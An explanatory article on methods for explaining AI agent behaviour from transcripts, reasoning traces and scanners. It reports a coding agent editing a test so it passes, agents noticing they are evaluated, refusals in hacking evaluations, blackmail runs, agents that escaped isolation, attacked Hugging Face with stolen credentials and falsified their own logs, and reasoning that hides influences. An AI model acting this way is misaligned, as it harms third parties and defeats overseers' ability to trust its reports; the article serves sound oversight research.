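# Explaining AI model behaviour from reasoning traces and evaluation batteries

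## What transcripts, reasoning traces and evaluation batteries can explain

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. Companies offer these models as chatbots and as agents, which run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code executor, and choose their own steps towards a goal. Both sometimes do things that nobody asked for or expected. The two main sources of evidence about why are the record of what the model wrote and did, and the results of running it again many times under controlled conditions.

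The record of a model's behaviour has become much more detailed since developers began training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This working, called the chain of thought, often reads like a person's account of their reasons. How far it can be accepted as an explanation depends on what one wants explained.

### From prompt to answer

A reasoning model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text. The chain comes before the answer, with a marker between them, and every token of the answer depends on both the prompt and the chain. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails, then draws on all of this for its reply.

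Agents alternate between reasoning and acting. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The software adds the tool's output to the text, and the model continues from there. *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a short example. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes that it needs the date first and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. It then works out that tomorrow is 20 April, calls a weather tool with that date, and answers from the result. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model reuses the date without calling the date tool again. It probably does so because the date was already in the text, but this is an inference, since the example doesn't include a rerun with the date removed.

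Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the structure of such a run as a formula:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ contains the opening instructions, G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. Each G_k depends on everything before it, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

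### What the record holds

A transcript is the full record of one run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual contents: the instructions and user messages, the model's replies and tool calls, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps, token counts and error codes. The transcript also includes the reasoning trace, the chain of thought from that run, if the developer makes it available. An investigator also needs to know the scaffold, the software that manages the model's calls, tools and context.

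The routine parts of the record can matter most. Dubois and colleagues describe an example from AgentHarm, a test set for harmful behaviour by agents. Its error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers noticed this only later.

Most people who read the "reasoning" of a commercial model are reading a summary of it. As of October 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use the model) returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return no thinking text unless developers request it. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, says that OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary only on request. OpenAI does report how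 many reasoning tokens a response used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the model generates full thoughts and the API returns summaries of them when a developer turns that option on. A newer Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, warns that a summary may be empty or missing.

DeepSeek's API, by contrast, returns the chain of thought itself, in a field beside the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, also expose the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* includes conventions for passing that text on, and says the company's hosted models will not offer it for now.

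The summarising model writes a reasoning summary in its own words, so a telling phrase in the summary may not appear in the original reasoning. The original may also contain things that the summary leaves out. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may well be true, but outside investigators cannot check this without the originals.

### One run among many

A model given the same prompt twice usually produces two different runs. The simplest reason is that it samples its tokens. If it gives token i the score z_i, it picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes the model pick the highest-scoring tokens more often, and at temperature 0, by convention, the software always picks the top one.

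That does not make runs repeatable in practice, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of a long sum can change its last digits. When two candidate tokens score almost the same, such a change can alter which one scores higher. Thinking Machines Lab, in a September 2025 paper quoted by Willison (2025), traces most of this variation to server load, which changes the size of the batches in which the server processes requests. Agent runs also vary because tools and websites do not always respond in the same way or at the same speed.

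Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary when the same evaluation is repeated. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software faults with automatic tests for the repair, and ran twelve configurations (three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings) ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten repetitions, depending on the configuration. Results varied even at temperature 0, where the model Qwen3-32B on the R2E-Gym scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

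Results on a single task vary between attempts far more than these averages suggest. On R2E-Gym, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on about 37% of tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger model on a simpler scaffold, was more consistent, but its results would still be mixed on 27%. Anyone who used a single failed transcript from one of these tasks to explain why the agent cannot do it would be mistaken, because the agent sometimes succeeds.

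Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about reasoning in *Thought Branches*. They consider a single chain of thought inadequate for claims about causes, because it is one draw from the distribution of chains that a prompt can produce. A single draw that contains a behaviour does prove that the behaviour can occur under those conditions, which is sometimes all anyone needs to know, but it doesn't show whether the rate is one in two or one in ten thousand. Not seeing a behaviour in a few runs is also weak evidence. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in ten runs is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

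### What counts as an explanation

In an invented example, a company gives a coding agent a small software project with one failing test and the instruction "Make the test suite pass." The test fails because a function miscounts the days in leap years. The agent runs the tests, reads the function, opens the test file, changes the expected value from 366 to 365, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. Its reasoning trace contains the sentence "The expected value looks outdated, so I will update it."

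One possible explanation for why the agent edited the test is that the instruction asked for passing tests, and that the agent would have repaired the function if given a different instruction. This explains the behaviour by the conditions under which it occurs. Another kind of explanation identifies the computations inside the model that turned this input into that edit. A third concerns training, where the developer may have rewarded the model for passing tests without checking how it passed them. These explanations could all be true, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

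Transcripts and repeated tests mainly help with the behavioural answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use "explanation" only in this sense, to mean a claim about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The experiment shows that the names affected how often the model made the error, but not what happened inside the model when it read them or what in its training made them so influential.

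Internal activations are the numbers a model computes in its layers as it processes each token. Researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into words or labels, but the tools have a mixed record of finding the causes of a model's behaviour.

People use the word "introspection" for two different activities, which causes some confusion. Sometimes they mean that investigators examine a model's record, for example by reading the trace of the agent that edited the test. At other times they mean that the model reports on itself, as when someone asks the agent afterwards why it made the edit. "Transcript analysis" is a clearer name for the first activity, and "self-report" for the second. A self-report need not draw on anything inside the model that an observer lacks, because the model may just reread the transcript and guess, as a stranger would. For this reason Karvonen and colleagues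 use the term "self-explanation", which they say implies neither introspection nor privileged access to internal states.

### Six claims about the edited test

An investigator of the invented case could try to establish at least six things, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest. All the figures are also invented.

The transcript shows that the agent changed one number in the test file and left the function alone. When there are thousands of transcripts, scanners (automated searches for a pattern) can find the ones worth reading. The investigator should rely on the tool calls rather than the agent's closing message, because "all tests pass" is accurate but misleading. The investigator should also check whether the file containing the function was write-protected. If it was, the agent could not have repaired the function, and its edit to the test would need a different interpretation.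 Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with such faults in the environment first, since they can distort later measurements.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs requires repeated runs from the same starting point, with a scanner or a judge model (a language model that decides whether a transcript shows the behaviour) to count the cases. If an agent edits the test in 12 of 40 runs, the estimated rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 44%. Dubois and colleagues argue that exploring transcripts, though necessary, is not rigorous evidence without systematic statistics of this sort.

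Investigators can test which inputs change the behaviour with a counterfactual experiment, in which they rerun the task with one thing altered. When the investigator replaces the instruction with "Fix the bug that the failing test reveals", the edits fall from 12 in 40 to 1 in 40. This is good evidence of a cause, because the investigator made the change and held the rest constant. Outsiders can also run the experiment, since it doesn't require access to the reasoning. However, it is hard to change only one thing. The new instruction removes the demand for a passing suite and adds the information that there is a bug, and either change could have reduced the edits.

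The sentence about the outdated value looks like the turning point, and resampling can test whether it led to the edits. The investigator restarts the model many times from just before that sentence and checks whether the edits become rarer when the sentence does not come back. Seemingly important sentences can matter little. When Macar and colleagues studied runs that ended in blackmail, they found that the models' statements about self-preservation had very little effect on the outcome. A different method, the faithfulness test, checks whether the written reasoning reflects the factors that produced the answer. The two methods can give different results because a sentence can influence what follows without being a true account of why the model acted.

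Provider policy limits this kind of work. Anthropic requires developers to return its thinking blocks unmodified, and OpenAI supplies reasoning only as encrypted items, so outsiders cannot remove a sentence from the raw chain of thought and have the model continue from that point. Macar and colleagues used models whose chains they could read and resample, such as DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models. It is uncertain whether findings on those models hold for the leading hosted ones.

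The fifth claim is about what the model took itself to be doing. The agent may have treated the test as mistaken and corrected it in good faith, or treated it as correct and altered it anyway, using the remark about an outdated value as cover. Both readings fit the transcript and the 30% rate. Investigators can ask the model for a self-report, apply activation-reading tools, or look for a condition under which the two readings predict different behaviour. For example, they could add a comment to the test file stating that 366 is correct and comes from the official specification. An agent that was merely mistaken should then leave the number alone. If it edits the test anyway, the good-faith reading becomes much less plausible, though an agent that overlooked the comment would also make the edit. Whether a model "takes itself" to be doing anything is disputable, so in practice it is safest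 to treat the phrase as shorthand for the description that best predicts the model's behaviour across such cases.

The last question is what the model would do elsewhere. Investigators study this with an evaluation battery, a structured set of tests that they run repeatedly under controlled conditions and interpret together. A battery for this case might vary the programming language, the kind of check that fails, the pressure to finish and the signs that someone is watching. It must also measure the right construct, meaning the property at issue. Editing test files is different from being willing to cheat, because many test files need editing. Rerunning the leap-year project, however many times, would not show whether the agent alters tests only when the instruction demands a passing suite or disables any check that stands in its way. The first problem calls for better instructions, while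 the second means the agent should not have access to anything important.

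## Collecting transcripts and searching them at scale

The investigator of the leap-year case had one transcript to explain. An evaluation or a deployed product can produce thousands, many of them longer than 10,000 words, and the behaviour being studied may occur in only a few dozen. Before investigators can study its causes, they have to find those runs, count them and check that the records are complete.

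Dubois and colleagues divide this work into seven steps: define the purpose, build a database, explore the transcripts, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The steps reflect current practice, but few are based on controlled comparisons, and the team acknowledges that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments and anecdote.

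### Purpose and database

Their running example is Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string called the flag. They ran each exercise ten times, for a total of 400 runs, and wanted to know whether the scores fairly measured ability.

The background facts an investigator needs depend on the purpose of the investigation. The agents worked on a Linux machine with Bash and Python, could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run and could submit as many flags as they liked. Their instructions described cybersecurity tasks without mentioning an evaluation. Unlimited submissions give an agent more chances to make a lucky guess, and a tight token limit can cut off an agent that was about to succeed, so the scores mean little to a reader who doesn't know these settings.

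To build the database, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs, gave the data fields standard names and checked that each combination of model and evaluation had the same number of runs. Removing incomplete runs is reasonable when studying ability but riskier when studying odd behaviour, because something the agent did may have caused the run to be incomplete. An investigator should at least count the incomplete runs and read a few before discarding them.

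Dubois and colleagues did this work in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that the company Meridian Labs built with AISI. According to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, it can import transcripts from several common logging systems, run text-matching or model-based scanners over thousands of them in parallel, compare the results with human labels and return everything as data tables. By default, the function that turns a transcript into text for a custom scanner leaves out the system messages, which often contain the agent's main instructions. A scanner meant to detect disobedience would need them. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is a comparable tool, and Dubois and colleagues credit its developers with reporting the leaked file path in AgentHarm.

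### Choosing which transcripts to read

An investigator needs to read some transcripts before running an automated search to know what to search for. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. When one moment matters, they suggest reading about five turns on either side of it.

If the runs have scores, the sample should include passing and failing runs, runs that scored close to the threshold, and failures on tasks the agent was expected to solve. Tasks with mixed results across attempts are especially useful for finding causes, because the runs had the same starting point but different outcomes. Comparing a success with a failure can suggest what made the difference, but it won't prove it.

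The sample should also include both long and short transcripts, since their patterns can differ. Runs that ended close to a message or token limit may indicate a faulty tool or a badly designed task. A success after suspiciously few steps may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut, such as a flag left somewhere it shouldn't have been. Dubois and colleagues also suggest checking runs with tool errors, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

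A sample chosen in these ways is useful for finding problems but useless for estimating how common they are, because the investigator selected transcripts likely to contain them. Estimating frequency requires drawing some transcripts at random. If 5% of transcripts contain a problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For a problem in 1% of transcripts, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling rare but very important categories, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, at a higher rate. The investigator must then weight the results back to the true proportions before reporting an overall figure.

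### From keywords to a scanner

The agents' scores on the hacking tasks were unexpectedly low. When Dubois and colleagues read some of the failures, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry".

The keyword search found a few cases and missed many others. Models worded their refusals in different ways, the wording changed between model generations, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords. Keywords can also match text that isn't a refusal, such as when an agent writes "sorry" after a typing error and carries on. A longer list would have caught more refusals, but probably with more false alarms, and it would still have missed an agent that avoided the task without saying so.

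Reading transcripts also let them narrow the question from whether they could trust the evaluation to whether refusals were causing failures. They defined four categories for a model-based scanner: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes meaningful progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it refuses persistently and never tries). They had the scanner read whole transcripts because stopping at the first refusal, though it would have taken less compute, would have grouped agents that objected and then did the work with agents that never started.

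In early trials the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they rewrote the prompt to make its job clearer. They also advise defining every category with positive and negative examples, supplying facts missing from the transcript (such as the intended solution, if the scanner is looking for cheating), and including an "other" category for unforeseen cases. Scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Requiring a quotation or line number reduces these errors and helps a person check the scanner's reports quickly. A new model may interpret the same prompt differently, so the scanner must be validated again whenever its model changes.

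Text matching can find fixed phrases such as "command not found" with little compute and no language model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a ready-made scanner for calls to unavailable tools, and others for refusals and for signs that a model recognises an evaluation.

### The study of 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI had already combined these methods in a 2025 case study of its own hacking tests. Nine models from two developers, labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, made ten attempts at each of 71 private tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the work, explains that the institute wanted more than pass rates because they don't show why an agent failed, and agents with similar pass rates may differ in how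 often they misreport progress or take disruptive actions.

The researchers looked for faults that would make the scores misleading and for each model's characteristic failures. They began by reading failed attempts at ten tasks. Then they measured simple properties of every transcript, such as its length, its message types and the tools the agent called. Finally, they ran keyword searches and a model-based scanner.

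Transcript length alone revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its pass rate was a poor measure of its ability because it hadn't tried to solve the task in at least 30% of its attempts. AISI could not tell from these data how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had tried.

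Keyword search worked much better here than it did for Dubois and colleagues, because the refusals used stock phrases. One such phrase appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. A usage-policy warning from the developer appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts.

Other models gave up more gradually. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer and longer messages as a task went on, and longer messages tended to come with fewer tool calls. A1 once addressed the user as "My dearest friend" before explaining that the obstacles were insurmountable. AISI also found that A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high". Investigators should therefore check in the transcripts that a setting took effect, rather than rely on the configuration file.

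The scanner, GPT-4.1, read one message at a time and answered whether the message contained a given statement or its equivalent, such as a claim that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. AISI had first given it whole transcripts and found the results less reliable. This is consistent with the choice Dubois and colleagues made, because a resignation is visible in one message, while a partial refusal becomes apparent only when the agent later resumes work. On ten unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 contained claims that the task was unsolvable, requests for more information or instructions to the user.

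The two newest models, A4 and B5, hardly ever triggered the scanner. For B5 this is weak evidence of good behaviour, because more than three quarters of its commentary messages were empty, the scanner was instructed to mark empty messages as not containing the statement, and it did not read reasoning traces. The keyword search had found refusals or policy warnings in a substantial share of B5's transcripts.

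Scanning 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30. Scanning all 6,390 at that rate would cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because successful runs are shorter. AISI checked the scanner only by looking at some of its positive and negative answers, and recommends a proper statistical validation instead.

### Validating a scanner

To validate a scanner, people label a set of transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. The set should include every category, uncertain cases, and transcripts the scanner did not flag, which may contain cases it missed. Labellers should not see the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for factual questions, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but judgements of harm or tone need several people and a measure of how far they agree. Evaluation batteries that use judge models need the same kind of check.

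Dubois and colleagues validated their refusal scanner on 400 transcripts that one of the researchers had labelled. They report an F1 score of 0.998 for whether a refusal occurred, and 99.0% accuracy across the four categories. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flags that are right, with recall (R), the share of real cases that the scanner flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A score of 0.998 is close to perfect, but the account names GPT-5 as the scanner's model and then attributes the scores to Sonnet 4. It also doesn't explain how the 400 Cybench runs relate to the database, which held 1,247 transcripts from 15 challenges.

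The researchers noticed in the results that some agents had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the environment was faulty. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behaviour and tested the revised scanner against the same labelled set. The second test probably overstates the scanner's performance, because they had revised the definition in response to those same transcripts.

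Another problem with the wider definition is that some tasks are unsolvable, and it wrongly counts an agent as refusing when it says so after an honest attempt. An investigator who uses this definition may overestimate how much the model could do if it were more willing. Checking the scanner against human labels would not reveal the error, because both follow the same definition.

### Correcting a rate for scanner errors

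Suppose a scanner searches 1,000 transcripts for some behaviour and flags 80 of them, or 8%. Validation has shown that its sensitivity (also called recall) is 0.80, meaning it flags 80% of the transcripts that contain the behaviour. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning it wrongly flags 5% of the transcripts that don't.

If π is the true rate, q the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the flags consist of correct ones and false alarms:

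q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

The true rate is 4%, half of what the scanner appeared to find. The counts show why:

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 912 | 920 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

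Only 32 of the 80 flags are right. The scanner rarely flags a clean transcript, but there are 24 times as many clean transcripts as real cases, so false alarms outnumber correct flags. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The scanner classifies 944 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly, but a scanner that never flagged anything would classify 960 correctly.

For rare behaviours, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity, which is itself an estimate. If the specificity was estimated from 100 labelled clean transcripts, its standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. At 0.99, the corrected rate would be 8.9%. At 0.91, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms could account for every flag. With so small a validation set, we can conclude only that the rate is between zero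 and about 9%.

Sensitivity is hard to estimate because the 8 missed cases are scattered among 920 unflagged transcripts. Someone who reads a random 100 of those has about a 40% chance of finding none. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people read what it flags. This still leaves out any cases the broader scanner misses.

Scanner errors also distort comparisons, which matter more than single rates for studying causes. Suppose a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 8% of runs under one instruction and 6% under another. The corrected rates are 4% and 1.3%, a reduction of two thirds rather than a quarter. A scanner can also show a difference where none exists if it performs differently in the two conditions. If the behaviour occurs in 20% of runs under both instructions, but one instruction produces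 longer transcripts in which the sensitivity drops to 0.60, the scanner will flag 20% of one group and 16% of the other. To rule this out, the investigator has to validate the scanner separately in each condition.

Once the labels are reliable, ordinary statistics apply, but the analysis has to account for the similarity between runs of the same task. Because of this similarity, ten runs each of 40 tasks carry less information than 400 unrelated runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the effective sample size is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73. Dubois and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, which estimate the variation between tasks and between runs separately. They also suggest confirming a finding with an independent signal. For example, if a scanner flags agents as struggling, error rates and completion times should rise as well.

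### When the record is incomplete or false

All of this assumes that the transcripts accurately record what happened. An incident in July 2026 tested that assumption. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

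*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

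OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. They also included few agents that stayed out of the attack, so they can't be used to estimate how common it was for agents to join. For the final stage, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The larger set allowed the investigators to correct at least one misreading. They had thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

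To check the coverage of the full set of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. With a sample of only 100, however, 93 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The method is sound and easy to copy wherever two records of the same events exist. It misses activity that left no message, including communication through other channels, which the investigators believe was a small minority.

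Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others had lost segments when the agent's computing environment reset. Individual actions had no timestamps, which made it hard to tell whether one agent's message came before another's decision. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours.

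At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but they could not rule them out, because a successful one might leave no trace in the transcript.

An early scan for deception missed all of these records. The investigators found them through follow-up analysis and then ran a dedicated scan, which produced the figure of 96. That scan also missed several cases they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

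In the leap-year case, the tool calls were better evidence than the agent's closing message. Relying on tool calls is good advice only if the agent could not alter the record of them. If it might have done so, the investigator needs a second record from a system outside the agent's control, such as the logs of the service it contacted. The raw reasoning also helped in this incident, because agents wrote openly in it about altering their transcripts, and a scan for attempts to manipulate the reasoning itself found none.

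Nobody could have read this material in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Some errors went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain.

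The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the same model, acting as the analyst, had misled them on purpose, though they noticed no instance of it. Using an analyst from a different model family would lessen this worry, but its findings would still need checking against human labels.

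Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify solutions obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The same belief led them to falsify the records, at least in the reasoning that the investigators saw.

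The evidence for the motive is a classification of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An analysis agent found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, so these figures barely separate the two explanations. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The conclusion is plausible and many quotations support it, but it is an interpretation of what agents wrote, not an experimental result. Judging whether an agent intended harm requires more evidence than its stated reasons.

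The investigation had other limits, which its report acknowledges. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI supplied all the data and could remove confidential material from the published text. The investigators also say they wanted companies to remain willing to invite outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

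### What to save

Repeating a run means starting again from the same conditions, even though the outcome may differ. The gaps in these studies suggest what an investigator should save at the time:

- the exact model version, and the weights if they are available
- the temperature, reasoning setting, token limit and any random seed
- the system prompt, the task and every message that the scaffold inserts automatically
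- the scaffold's code, including its limits on steps and its use of other agents
- the environment: initial files, installed tools, permissions, network access and the responses of outside services
- the full sequence of messages, tool calls, raw outputs and errors, with a timestamp for each
- the reasoning, in whatever form the provider returns it
- the reason the run stopped, and any resets or lost segments
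- the scorer's code, the score and what the agent knew about the scoring
- messages exchanged with other agents, and any storage they shared
- the search that selected the transcripts, and the scanner's prompt, model version, answers and human labels

The agent should not be able to change the saved copy. An investigator who may want to restart a run from the middle also needs to save the environment at intermediate points, because a transcript contains only what the agent saw, not the state of every file on the machine.

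A complete record is still not enough if researchers can no longer run the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI later deactivated. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not query it to test whether, for example, those agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nobody would read their transcripts.

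## Checking whether the written reasoning reveals what drove the answer

Wijk and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning to infer why the agents attacked Hugging Face. This inference holds only if the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected the factors that produced the behaviour. Reading a trace more closely cannot show whether it is faithful, because an unfaithful trace can be just as fluent and sensible. Researchers have therefore designed tests in which they plant one of the factors, so that they know it in advance.

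### The planted-hint test

Researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose it picks D. They then ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the new chain of thought mentions it. They repeat this for many questions and report how often the chain of thought mentions the hint when the answer switches to the hinted option. If 60 of 200 answers switch this way and 15 of those 60 chains mention the hint, the rate is 25%.

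The count excludes the other 140 cases because a model that did not follow the hint need not mention it, and the hint may not have affected the answer of a model that would have picked C anyway. The count covers only what the model writes before it answers, not its replies to later questions about what influenced it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted influences in prompts and found that models often gave plausible-looking explanations that left those influences out. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues inserted errors into the chain of thought. If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted, the model was probably not relying on that part of the text.

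In 2025 Anthropic ran the hint test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were neutral, such as the professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

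Reasoning that omitted the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Mentions also tended to be rarer on harder questions. Anthropic then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its reasoning would report more of it. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases but, in most of the scenarios, mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

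Newer models still leave hints out of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found such omissions in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar pattern in one of the company's leading models. In a test on health questions, the patient's opinion shifted the model's answers while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. However, the model's final replies cited the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these disclosures.

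A trace that omits a hint that influenced the answer is incomplete, but the rest of its text may still have mattered. The hint may have led the model to generate arguments for C that then influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by copying the hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that a trace is faithful either, since a trace can mention the professor's opinion and still misstate how much it affected the answer.

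### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

Ordinary prompts rarely contain a note with the answer, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning about plain factual questions. They asked pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and searched for pairs where a model tended to answer both the same way.

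One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the example the researchers show, it compared the northern and southern hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, and in the example shown it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that something other than geography influenced the answer, perhaps a tendency to answer "no" to questions worded this way.

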